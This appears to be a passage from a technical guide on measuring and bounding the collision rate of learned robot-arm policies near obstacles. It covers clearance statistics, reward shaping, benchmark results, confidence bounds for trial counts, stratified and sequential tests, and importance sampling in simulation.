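Large errors are extremely rare under a Gaussian distribution but more likely under a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. With its variance scaled to match σ = 5 mm, the Student t gives a 2.4% chance of contact at 10 mm, close to the Gaussian's 2.3%. At 20 mm the chance is 0.24%, about 75 times the Gaussian figure, and at 25 mm (5σ) it is about 0.1%, compared with 0.00003%. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of contact at a single moment, the arm would need 46 mm of clearance under the Student t, compared with 18.6 mm under the Gaussian.

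A few dozen passes are too few to distinguish the two distributions, which differ mainly in events that happen less than once in a hundred passes. There is also good reason to expect heavy tails on a real arm, because scenes differ in difficulty. Suppose σ is 4 mm in 99% of episodes and 12 mm in the other 1%, when glare hides the edge of the post. The overall standard deviation is 4.2 mm, and a Gaussian with that standard deviation gives a risk below 1 in a million at 20 mm. The actual risk is 4.8 in 10,000, almost all of it from the episodes with glare.

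A stochastic policy can also fail in a way that has nothing to do with scatter around a good path. It may occasionally produce a route that leads through the obstacle, like the simulated policy of Patil and colleagues that mixed two demonstrated groups of routes. If this happens in a share ε of episodes, the risk at one moment becomes

P(contact) = ε + (1 − ε) Φ(−d/σ)

With ε = 1 in 5,000 and σ = 5 mm, the collision risk is 2.3 in 10,000 when the good route passes 20 mm from the obstacle and 2.0 in 10,000 at 25 mm. Moving the good route even farther away barely reduces the risk, because nearly all the remaining collisions happen on the bad route. That risk goes away only if the policy stops producing the bad route or another layer blocks it.

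### A reward that leaves no margin

Training can also reduce clearance. A reward that subtracts points for contact but not for closeness is the same at 1 mm from the obstacle as at 100 mm. If it also subtracts points for every time step, the highest-scoring path is the shortest one that just misses the obstacle.

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) measured this on a simulated arm that had to reach past two upright pillars with a radius of 30 mm. The policy received the goal and the gripper's position and velocity, but not the pillars' radius or their current positions, which drifted up to 15 mm around fixed points. One group of policies trained with a penalty for contact only, and another with an additional penalty that began 80 mm from a pillar's surface and grew with the square of the distance into that zone. Each group consisted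 of 30 training runs, and each trained policy attempted 50 goals.

The smallest clearance on the way to the goal averaged 9.6 mm with the contact penalty alone and 47.9 mm with the proximity penalty. Hao then made the pillars thicker without retraining. The table shows the share of episodes in which the arm reached the goal without a collision.

| Pillar radius | Contact penalty only | With proximity penalty |
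|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 45 mm | 22.8% | 94.3% |
| 50 mm | 17.2% | 93.5% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

At the original radius, the two groups' success rates were equal within chance variation, so comparing those rates would not have revealed the difference in margin. Adding 5 mm to the radius, no more than the wear or misplacement one might find in a real cell, raised the first group's collision rate from 6.5% to 30.1%.

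These figures allow a rough check of the clearance formula. The policies could not see the pillar's radius, so each extra millimetre of radius reduced the clearance by exactly a millimetre. In the first group, clearance varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 5.9 mm. Using this value for σ, the formula predicts collision rates of 5%, 22% and 53% at radii of 30, 35 and 40 mm, while the simulated rates were 6.5%, 30% and 67%. At 55 mm, the formula predicts more than 99%, but the simulated rate was 90%. The formula gets the trend right, but its errors are noticeable even where collisions are common, and this test does not show that it is accurate for collision rates near 1 in 10,000.

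Hao also tried simpler remedies. Raising the contact penalty 25-fold left the average clearance at 9.9 mm. Raising it 50-fold increased the clearance to 17.3 mm, but only 2 of 10 training runs still succeeded safely in at least half of their episodes at the largest radius. Showing the policy the pillars' positions and size made no clear difference, and policies with the contact penalty alone still collided in 83% of episodes at 55 mm. Hao suggests, but did not test, that the policy had little reason to use this information because the penalty for touching a pillar was so small.

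With the wider margin, the average path was 19% longer, and the policies with the proximity penalty missed more goals at the far edge of the workspace. The learned policies also did not adjust their margin for larger pillars, so their clearance shrank from 47.9 to 22.9 mm as the radius increased, and they collided in 5.3% of episodes at the largest radius. A conventional planner with access to the pillars' positions and radius kept about 49 mm of clearance at every radius and never collided, although its paths were more than twice as long.

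The simulated pillars had no solid body, so the gripper could pass through them for a small penalty, and the program did not count contacts with the rest of the arm. The steep decline is therefore partly due to the mild consequences of contact. The policies with the proximity penalty had no collisions at the original radius, but with 1,500 episodes the 95% upper bound is still 0.2%, twenty times the operator's limit. That bound may be too low, because it assumes the episodes were independent and they came from only 30 trained policies.

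### Obstacles that the training data lacked

Hao's policies trained with the pillars in place, whereas SafeLIBERO, introduced in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tests a VLA by adding an obstacle to a task it has already learned. SafeLIBERO takes 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark in which objects rarely get in the arm's way, and adds everyday items such as a milk carton. At Level I the obstacle stands near the object to pick up, and at Level II it stands across the path. Each task has 50 random arrangements per level, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

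The VLA π0.5, already fine-tuned on LIBERO, collided in 83% of episodes. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with a different design, collided in 80% to 94% of episodes, depending on the group of tasks. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 again and added a third level, in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode. Both studies measured these rates as a baseline for safety filters, so the figures below are for the policy without a filter.

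| Group of tasks | Level I: beside the target | Level II: across the path | Level III: moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| Object | 83.0% | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| Goal | 95.0% | 64.5% | 90.0% |
| Long | 86.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Average | 88% | 77% | 76% |

False contacts in the simulator can't explain rates this high, since Wilkinson and colleagues confirmed about nine in ten of the recorded collisions for an unfiltered policy. On average, an obstacle beside the target was more dangerous than one across the path, presumably because the gripper has to go close to it whichever way it approaches. But neither team reports how the collision rate varies with measured clearance, so SafeLIBERO doesn't provide a curve like Φ(−d/σ).

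In *Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching*, Clémente, Brunswic and colleagues (2026) trained a flow-matching policy to pick up a cube and bring it to a target in simulation, and it succeeded in 99.8% of episodes. When they put an obstacle between the cube and the target, the same policy's success rate fell to about 21% over 256 starting conditions because the arm often hit the obstacle. Steering the sampling process away from the obstacle raised the success rate to 81%.

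These policies had learned routes through space that used to be empty. If an object now stands on such a route, the clearance d is negative and the formula gives a collision probability above one half. Reducing σ then raises the probability, because a more precise arm hits the object more reliably. If the obstacle is close to the route but not on it, the average route is clear and only the scatter causes collisions, so changing the clearance by a few millimetres or reducing σ can change the collision rate many times over.

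Results on training data support this distinction. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) used a motion planner to generate 19,664 collision-free demonstrations around obstacles, then fine-tuned several VLAs on them. When fine-tuned on demonstrations without obstacles for comparison, π0.5 collided in 60.3% of test episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 64.0%. After training on the demonstrations with obstacles, π0.5 collided in 2.7% of episodes on tabletop tasks with familiar, static obstacles. The tests may differ in difficulty, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

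More data of the same kind helped less. In a harder test, with unfamiliar objects held in a simulated human hand, increasing the demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 lowered the collision rate from 12.7% to 10.0% for π0.5 and from 20.0% to 11.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. If the test had the 150 episodes of the main protocol, π0.5 went from roughly 19 collisions to 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

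Cui and colleagues also varied the tabletop scenes. Replacing a familiar obstacle with an unseen one raised the rate from 2.7% to 3.3%, a difference of one or two episodes in a few hundred. Rearranging the objects raised it to 6.3%. For the arm at the post, this suggests that moving the post may be a bigger problem than changing its colour. If the post was in the same spot in every demonstration, the policy may have memorised a route through the room, as Hao's policies did, and would then keep to that route if someone moved the post by 20 mm.

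A policy trained on many paths around obstacles can still pass too close to them. In *Deep Reactive Policy*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated paths that a planner had routed around obstacles. The network takes in a cloud of 3D points from depth cameras and outputs joint movements directly, without starting from random noise. It still had frequent minor collisions, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the planner's paths ignoring the arm's dynamics and to small imitation errors building up over a long motion. They then trained it further to copy a controller that knew the exact obstacle shapes and respected the arm's dynamics. In static scenes, the share of attempts that reached the goal without a collision rose from 58% to 85%. The network could already go around obstacles, and the extra training mostly corrected its path near them.

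Recording a robot's path with the obstacle present and again with it removed can show which problem the robot has. If the paths are the same, the policy is ignoring the obstacle and avoids it only by chance or by repeating a memorized path. When Cui and colleagues removed every obstacle from the tabletop scenes, π0.5 took a direct path instead of repeating the detours it had learned, which is a good sign that the detours were a response to the obstacles. However, they only illustrate this behavior and don't report how often it happened.

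### Measuring the curve on a particular robot

Published figures can't supply σ, the shape of the tails or the share of wrong routes for another arm, so the operator has to measure them. The most useful quantity is the smallest clearance in each pass. A pass contains a contact exactly when this minimum reaches zero, so its distribution already accounts for the whole motion, and nobody has to choose between the models of how the error changes over time. A measurement could go as follows:

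1. Replace the post with a soft dummy that looks the same to the cameras and has a contact sensor. A dummy that looks different may change the policy's path.
2. Choose several settings, for example by moving the dummy so that the usual path would clear it by 5, 10, 15 and 20 mm.
3. Run the settings in random order, with parts, trays and lighting as in normal production and with fresh random numbers for the policy. Testing one setting per day would mix the effect of clearance with that of the day.
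4. Record the smallest clearance in every pass. Joint readings give the position of the arm but not of a part that has slipped, so the part needs a camera or another external sensor.
5. For each setting, plot the share of passes with a contact and its upper confidence bound against the average smallest clearance that the arm actually achieved.
6. Compare the recorded clearances with a Gaussian distribution, paying most attention to the lowest values, and examine separately any pass that took a different route.

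The achieved clearance matters in the fifth step because a policy that sees the dummy may move away from it. If the dummy is placed 10 mm closer and the arm still passes at the same distance, the policy is adapting, like the planner in Hao's comparison. If the clearance shrinks by the full 10 mm, the policy is following a fixed route. Moving the dummy also makes the scene less like those in training, so a sudden jump in collisions at one setting may be due more to the unfamiliar scene than to the distance.

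At 60 episodes an hour, the 500 passes at each setting take a little over eight hours. If the smallest clearance is Gaussian with σ = 5 mm, the operator should expect about 79 contacts at 5 mm, 11 at 10 mm, fewer than one at 15 mm and almost certainly none at 20 mm. The measured part of the curve therefore ends well short of the clearance at which the arm will work. Extending it to 20 mm means extrapolating from near misses, and the result depends on the tails of the distribution, which are the hardest part to observe. A wrong route that occurs once in 5,000 episodes would probably not appear in these 2,000 passes.

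## Measuring the collision rate by trials on the robot

The most direct way to estimate the collision rate is to run the arm past the post at its normal working clearance and count the collisions. This avoids guessing the tails of the clearance distribution, because the trials sample the real distribution. The drawback is that it takes many episodes.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the system. Record the version of the policy, its sampling settings, the number of actions it executes per chunk, the speed limit, the gripper, the cameras and every safety setting. Changing any of them starts a new test.
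2. Write down the scene sampler, which is the rule that picks the starting scene of each episode. Here it could be "take the next part from the production line, in whatever tray it arrives".
3. Fix the number of episodes, or a rule for when to stop, before the first episode.
4. Run the episodes with fresh random numbers for the policy, and count every episode that starts.
5. Label each episode as clean or as a collision.
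6. Compute the upper confidence bound.
7. Report the bound with its confidence level, the numbers of episodes and collisions, the scene sampler, and any departure from the plan.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, ask testers to document the sampler and the number of episodes in advance. Their bounds require independent episodes from the same distribution, and improvised testing easily violates both conditions.

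The fourth step matters because faults and collisions can coincide. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an online service that tests policies on ten real robots. The service cancels the running evaluation when hardware fails and resumes it after maintenance. That is reasonable when measuring task success. But an arm that hits a post may trip its own protective stop, so a rule that discards faulted episodes could discard the collisions the test is meant to detect.

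Emergency stops by a person raise a similar problem, since nobody knows whether the arm would have hit something. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark of four policies sorting objects between bins, reports two different figures for these stops. For the policy ACT, the main results show three stops in 151 episodes (2.0%), but the breakdown of failures shows none. If each stop counted as a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate would be about 5% with three stops and 2% with none. The cautious choice is to count every such stop as a collision.

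Labelling errors also affect the bound. If the sensor on the post misses a tenth of all touches, the operator needs a ninth more clean episodes to support the same claim. A tester can check the sensor by deliberately touching the post lightly at different points. If the sensor detects all 59 of 59 touches, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is 5%. Each of the two bounds can fail 5% of the time, so a claim that relies on both has only 90% confidence.

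### A test without collisions

Suppose each episode has the same collision probability p and the episodes are independent. The chance that n episodes in a row are clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true collision rate were above the 95% upper bound, a test of n episodes would finish without a collision less than 5% of the time. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Without this approximation, the bound is 13.9% after 20 episodes without a collision and 5.8% after 50.

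Solving for n gives the number of clean episodes needed to support a given limit:

| Limit on the collision rate | Clean episodes needed at 95% confidence | Time at 60 episodes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% (the operator's limit) | 29,956 | 499 hours |

The operator's test takes about three weeks of running day and night, while testing for a limit of one in a million would take nearly six years. Three weeks is feasible because parts arrive continuously and a collision only spoils a part, so normal production can serve as the test.

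Robotics research rarely tests on this scale. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on VLAs and similar policies from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. Even if 20 trials were all free of collisions, the true collision rate could be more than a thousand times the operator's limit. PhAIL ran 165 episodes for each of its most-tested policies, and that many episodes without a collision would give an upper bound of 1.8%. Some recent work does report uncertainty. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for success rates over 30 rollouts per task. For gear assembly, 25 successes gave an interval of 66% to 93%.

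Trial counts are small partly because, in most real-robot benchmarks, a person has to set up the scene before every rollout (*From Rollout to Reset*, 2026). Gao and colleagues report that AutoEval, which automates resets and scoring, runs about 850 episodes of a drawer task on one robot in 24 hours, with three human interventions. At that pace, 29,956 episodes would take about 35 days. However, AutoEval starts using its scoring network once it is more than 95% accurate. That may be accurate enough for measuring success rates, but if even 1% of labels were wrong, the errors would outnumber collisions by a hundred to one when the collision rate is at the operator's limit. The reset policy also affects which starting scenes occur, so they may no longer match those in production.

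### What one collision costs

If the test produces k collisions, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with the sum over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n episodes are collisions. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the one for a clean test. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing the reliability of reinforcement learning policies, writes the same bound as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which most statistics software can compute. When collisions are rare, the 95% bound is about 3.0/n after no collisions, 4.7/n after one, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

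A single collision in 29,956 episodes therefore raises the bound from 1.0 to 1.6 in 10,000, and the arm fails the test. An operator who expects occasional collisions can plan a longer test that allows some. The table compares four such plans. Under each, an arm whose collision rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

| Collisions allowed | Episodes | Hours | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 100,000 |
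|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 499 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 790 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 1,050 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | about 77,500 | 1,290 | 46% | 99% |

Arms that are safer than required often fail the shortest test. An arm twice as safe as required fails almost four times out of five, and even an arm ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time.

Starting with the shortest plan and moving to the next one after a collision gives an arm extra chances to pass. An arm whose collision rate is exactly at the limit passes the clean test 5% of the time. A second chance raises its total probability of passing to 7.6%, and a third, which allows two collisions in 63,000 episodes, raises it to 9.4%. The operator can keep the total at 5% by dividing it between the stages in advance. With 2.5% for each of two stages, the arm passes after about 36,900 clean episodes, or otherwise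 after about 55,700 episodes with no more than one collision.

Restarting the count after each collision is worse, because an arm exactly at the limit will eventually complete 29,956 clean episodes in a row and pass. This takes 190,000 episodes on average, or a little over four months. A restart is legitimate only if somebody has changed the arm or the policy, and the report should still include the discarded attempts. Stopping early to fail an arm is always safe, because it can't increase the chance that a bad arm passes. With the clean test, an arm that collides once in 1,000 episodes fails after about 17 hours on average.

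### A tighter bound that uses a random draw

The Clopper-Pearson bound is usually more cautious than its stated confidence requires, because collisions are counted in whole numbers and the bound's error rate can't be exactly 5% for every true collision rate. Vincent and colleagues remove this excess caution with an older statistical method, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before computing the bound. This makes the error rate exactly 5%. No other bound with the same confidence underestimates the success rate by less on average.

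To apply this to collisions, count every clean episode as a success. After n clean episodes, the upper bound on the collision rate becomes

p = 1 − (0.05/V)^(1/n)

where V is a random number between 0 and 1, and the bound is zero if V is below 0.05. On average this comes to about 2/n, a third less than the usual 3/n. But one clean test in 20 would give a bound of exactly zero, whatever its length, and anyone unhappy with a result could draw V again. For a claim that other people will check, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the better choice.

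Vincent and colleagues tested their bound in simulation on five manipulation tasks after changing the colours of objects or surroundings. For each task, they computed 100 bounds from 40 rollouts each and compared them with the success rate measured over 1,000 rollouts. Depending on the task, 90 to 97 of the 100 bounds held, against a target of 95. They also tested a real arm trained to pour ice from a red cup. It succeeded in 4 of 50 episodes with a second red object in view and 38 of 50 without one, giving lower bounds on its success rate of 3.5% and 64.1%. The method needs only a yes-or-no outcome for each episode, so it works for collisions as well as successes.

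Their method for graded outcomes is less useful here. In principle, it could bound the whole distribution of the smallest clearance per episode, including the share of episodes in which the clearance reaches zero. The method adds the same margin to the observed share at every clearance. With 1,000 episodes the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, and shrinking it to 0.01 points would take about 150 million episodes.

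### Repeated scenes

Suppose a tester sets up 30 scenes, runs the arm ten times in each, and sees no collision in 300 episodes. The formula for independent episodes gives a bound of 1.0%. But repeats add less information than new scenes if some scenes are much more dangerous than others, as with policy B earlier. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which depends on the number of runs per scene m and the correlation ρ between outcomes in the same scene:

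design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 episodes carry about as much information as 300/5.5 ≈ 55 independent ones. The bound rises from 1.0% to 5.3%.

We can't estimate ρ from a test without collisions, because every outcome is the same, and the formula is only approximate for such a test. A safer method is to treat each scene as a single trial. Thirty scenes without a collision give a bound of 9.5% on the chance that a new scene produces a collision in ten runs. The bound also applies to the collision rate per episode, which can't be higher than that chance. This method works for any correlation within scenes, but it discards most of the data.

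Such correlations can be strong. In Arkhangelskiy's data, each PhAIL episode contains about 4.4 placements on average, and placement times within the same episode had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71. The correlation was weaker for whether a placement was complete by a given time, and a design effect of 2.25 fitted the results best. Collisions could be more or less strongly correlated than either.

The right unit to count depends on the claim. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks without resets, each job starts with the workspace as earlier jobs left it, so evaluators have to count a whole run as one observation or model the dependence between its jobs. The arm at the post has the same problem if a badly placed part disturbs the next tray. For claims about unfamiliar objects, the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting objects,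 because a thousand rollouts with five new parts still sample only five parts.

### Favourable resets, wear and picking the best policy

People who set up scenes can change the result without meaning to. Yakefu and colleagues compared three kinds of testers on two tasks. The people who had collected the training data tried to reproduce its range of placements, newcomers relied on the written instructions, and the developers of the models had an interest in good results. The developers got higher success rates because they placed objects where earlier runs had succeeded. Yakefu and colleagues call this the sweet-spot effect. The newcomers' results were less stable because they sometimes placed objects in favourable positions by chance and sometimes in unfavourable ones.

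RoboChallenge now shows the tester a reference image over the live camera view, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. The tester no longer chooses the layout, but the images come from held-out demonstrations. For a collision estimate, they would have to come from a random sample of production scenes, including the awkward ones. Small changes in layout can also affect a policy's performance. In PhAIL, moving the camera or the target bin so that they stood on opposite sides of the workspace lowered one policy's completion rate from 57.8% to 35.6%.

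Over three weeks, gripper pads wear and cameras shift. If the collision rate changes during the test but episodes stay independent, the bound for a clean test still holds for the average rate over the test period. It does not hold for the following month, when the pads are more worn. If wear is a concern, the operator can run part of the test with worn pads or repeat the test at the end of a maintenance interval.

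Selecting among policies also weakens the bound. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a policy for 299 episodes each, and every version has a true collision rate of 1%. Each version has a 5% chance of finishing without a collision, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 40%. If the team reports only that version, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The team can test the chosen version again with 299 new episodes, or require 528 collision-free episodes from every version at the start, which keeps the chance of any false pass below 5%.

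### Testing dangerous scenes more often

In the earlier example, 2% of parts lay rotated in their tray. The arm collided in 1 in 250 episodes with rotated parts, compared with 1 in 50,000 with straight parts. An ordinary test of 10,000 episodes would include only about 200 rotated parts and produce about one collision in total.

A stratified test divides the scenes into groups, or strata, tests some groups more often than they occur, and then weights the results by their real shares:

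estimated rate = Σ W k/n

Here W is the share of a stratum in production, k the number of collisions in it and n the number of episodes. Suppose the operator uses 2,240 rotated and 7,760 straight parts and sees the following:

| Stratum | Share W | Episodes n | Collisions k | W k/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 2% | 2,240 | 9 | 0.8 in 10,000 |
| Straight | 98% | 7,760 | 0 | 0 |

The raw rate is 9 in 10,000, but the weighted estimate is 0.8 in 10,000. With this split, the standard error is 0.56 in 10,000, compared with 1.0 in 10,000 for an ordinary test of the same length. An ordinary test would have to be about three times as long to reach 0.56.

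The upper bound improves much less, because it must also allow for risk that the trials did not reveal. One simple method is to compute a 97.5% upper bound for each stratum and add the weighted results. The rotated parts contribute 1.5 in 10,000 and the straight parts 4.7, for a total of 6.2 in 10,000. The straight parts account for three quarters of the total despite having no collisions in the trials, because they are so common that even a small undetected risk would noticeably raise the overall rate.

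If a test produces no collisions, having tested rotated parts more often loosens the upper bound on the collision rate. After 10,000 collision-free episodes in the natural proportions, the bound is 3.0 in 10,000. With the split above, it is 3.8 in 10,000, because fewer episodes tested the other 98% of parts, where a problem could remain undetected. Stratified trials are therefore good for estimating a collision rate and finding its causes, but they don't reduce the number of episodes needed to show that the rate is low unless the operator has other evidence about the common scenes.

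The shares W also have to match production. A scene with the post moved closer to the arm can't be a stratum, because it doesn't occur in production.

### Comparing two policies

An engineer who has retrained a policy may first want to know whether the new version collides less often than the old one. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a sequential test called STEP for comparing success rates. It works as follows:

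1. The tester sets the acceptable chance of a false result, such as 5%, and the maximum number of trials per policy.
2. Before the trials begin, a program works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping after each round. It divides the permitted error evenly over the rounds, so the total never exceeds the limit.
3. The tester runs one trial with each policy and looks up the two counts.
4. The test names the better policy, asks for another round, or ends without a decision when the trials run out.

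Running an ordinary fixed-size test again after every round pushes false results above the permitted rate, as Snyder and colleagues found when they tried this with a standard method in simulation. Extending a collision test after bad luck raises the chance of a false pass for the same reason.

STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods. The most relevant case for collisions is a simulated cube-stacking task in which one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3% of trials. STEP needed 225 trials per policy to tell them apart, while the two existing methods needed 329 and 417. Larger gaps take far fewer trials to detect. On a real robot, STEP needed 19 to 23 trials per policy to distinguish two versions of a towel-folding policy with success rates of 56% and 92%. But when two VLAs placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 real trials each,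 STEP reached no decision.

The towel trials repeated each of five starting conditions ten times, so they support a conclusion about those five conditions more strongly than one about towels in general. Snyder and colleagues stress that the guarantees depend on the trials being independent and drawn from one distribution.

STEP works with any definition of success, so an engineer can count an episode without a collision as a success and one with a collision as a failure. But low collision rates still require many episodes. To distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 with 80% probability, a conventional fixed-size test needs roughly 8,000 episodes with each policy. A sequential test might need fewer. Either test would show only which policy collides less often, and both policies could still exceed the operator's limit.

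Graded scores reduce the number of trials further in ordinary comparisons. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to such scores, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one such test cut hardware trials by about 45%. With a continuous score, 18 trials established a difference that took 80 with success and failure alone. Arkhangelskiy compares policies by the whole distribution of the time they need, and could tell the policies apart in two of three closely matched pairs with 25 to 30 rollouts per object. He calculates that a test of success rates would need 600 to 1,500 paired rollouts per object to detect a difference of five percentage points.

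These savings don't directly apply to rare collisions. The smallest clearance in each episode is a graded score, so a few dozen episodes may show that one policy stays further from the post on average. But they would almost certainly miss a rare wrong route through the post.

### Whether a second test would agree

A buyer or an inspector may repeat the operator's test and expect the same answer. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) examined how often repeated tests agree. ISO 9283, the standard for measuring the performance of industrial arms, recommends 20 to 50 samples per reference point. On an industrial arm, three adapted tests agreed almost perfectly, using far more samples than the standard recommends. On a humanoid robot that had to return its hand to a fixed point, the average error differed between 200 repetitions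 of the test, even with 700 samples in each.

Their remedy is to divide the scale of possible results into fixed intervals and report the midpoint of the interval that contains the measurement, so two slightly different measurements usually give the same reported value. With this method, 196 of 200 repeated tests on the humanoid agreed. In another experiment, they tested how well the humanoid followed speed commands, first with 240 trials and a week later with 222. Both tests gave an error score of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

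The agreement requires giving up some precision. In the speed test, the reported value is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, only to be within 0.078 of the true one. For a collision rate, that is 7.8 percentage points, or 780 times the operator's limit. The method can be more precise, but to measure a collision rate to within 1 in 10,000, its stopping rule would require about 86,000 clean episodes, and rounding would add further error. That is nearly three times as many episodes as the simple clean test needs, because the rule has to work for any bounded score.

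Two laboratories can run the same pass-or-fail collision test correctly on the same arm and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose the arm's true collision rate is 1 in 100,000 episodes, a tenth of the maximum allowed, and each laboratory runs 29,956 episodes and allows no collisions. Each has a 74% chance of passing the arm, so the chance that they disagree is 38%. If both instead allow three collisions in about 77,500 episodes, the chance of disagreement falls to less than 2%, but each laboratory then needs almost eight weeks of continuous running.

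## Estimating rare collisions in simulation and from near misses

A simulator can run episodes on many computers at once, and a simulated collision spoils no parts. Even so, running ordinary episodes and counting the collisions is slow when collisions are rare. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, give the relative error of such a count, which is its standard error divided by the true rate p, after N episodes:

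relative error = √((1 − p) / (N p))

If the true collision rate is 1 in 10,000, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about a million episodes, of which about 100 end in a collision. The collision-free test on the real arm needed only 29,956 episodes because it puts an upper limit on the rate rather than estimating it.

In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran 30,000 simulated pick-and-place episodes in under 14 hours on one graphics card. At that pace, a million episodes would take about 19 days. Kim's controller was a fixed script, and a VLA would take longer because its network has to run for every action chunk. The methods below need fewer episodes, but when they run in a simulator, they estimate the simulated arm's collision rate, which may differ from the real arm's.

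### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and weights the results to undo the bias. The stratified test of rotated parts was a simple version of this. Rotated parts made up 22.4% of its episodes instead of 2%, so each episode with a rotated part got a weight of 2/22.4, or about 0.09.

In general, let x stand for everything random in an episode, including the scene, the sensor noise and the policy's own noise. P(x) is its probability density in normal operation, and f(x) is 1 if the episode ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The tester draws x from a different density Q(x), called the proposal. The collision rate is

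p = ∫ f(x) P(x) dx = ∫ f(x) [P(x)/Q(x)] Q(x) dx

The second integral is the average of f times the weight w = P/Q over episodes drawn from the proposal. The estimate from N such episodes is therefore

p̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

It is correct on average if the proposal can produce every collision that normal operation can. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (E[f w²] − p²) / N

where E means the average over the proposal. Only the weights of episodes with a collision enter this formula.

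Suppose that under an ideal proposal, 10% of episodes end in a collision, and each of these has a weight of 0.001. The estimate then averages 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. Since E[f w²] is 0.1 × 0.001², the formula gives a relative error of 10% after 900 episodes instead of a million. At Kim's pace, 900 episodes take 25 minutes of computing.

The best possible proposal would produce only collisions, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and a single episode would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, but *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling, 2016) gives a practical version, in which a good proposal makes collisions more frequent while roughly preserving the relative frequency of each kind. If a proposal makes a likely kind of collision rare, that kind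 gets a very large weight and the variance grows.

### Biasing the scene or the policy's noise

Scenes are the easier choice because a few numbers, such as the part's position and rotation, may describe most of what matters. But the tester needs to know how often each value occurs in production, since that frequency is the P in every weight.

The policy's noise has a known distribution. For a flow-matching policy, the tester can shift the starting table of Gaussian noise by a fixed table m and give the draw the weight

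w = exp(−m·ε + |m|²/2)

where ε is the shifted noise that the policy receives, m·ε is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |m|² is the sum of the squares in m. Nobody needs to know the probability of the resulting motion, which is hard to compute for such policies. With a DDPM sampler, any noise that the tester shifts at later stages needs a weight too.

Finding a shift that sends the arm toward the post is harder. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues trained a generative model on simulated outcomes of a wheeled robot, a racing car and an F-16 fighter, then searched the model's noise values instead of searching the outcomes directly. Failures can lie in separate regions of outcome space with almost nothing between them, so a simple proposal that covers them all wastes samples on the gaps. The noise follows a smooth bell curve with no such gaps. An arm policy that starts from noise offers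 a similar space to search, although its noise produces actions rather than whole outcomes.

If the tester shifts the noise at every inference, the episode's weight is the product of the weights at each inference, so their variation compounds. If each weight has a second moment (the average of w²) of 1.1, the second moment of the product after 100 inferences is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If the shift makes collisions no more likely and their weights vary as much as those of other episodes, the estimate needs about 13,800 times as many episodes as plain simulation for the same precision. For Gaussian noise, the second moment is exp(|m|²), where m is the shift in standard deviations, so shifting just one of π0's 1,600 random numbers by 0.31 standard deviations at each inference is enough to give a second moment of 1.1.

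One remedy is to shift the noise only in the one or two inferences that take the arm past the post. All other steps then have a weight of exactly 1. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) argue that earlier methods do not scale to long sequences of decisions, and propose learning a proposal that depends on the system's current state.

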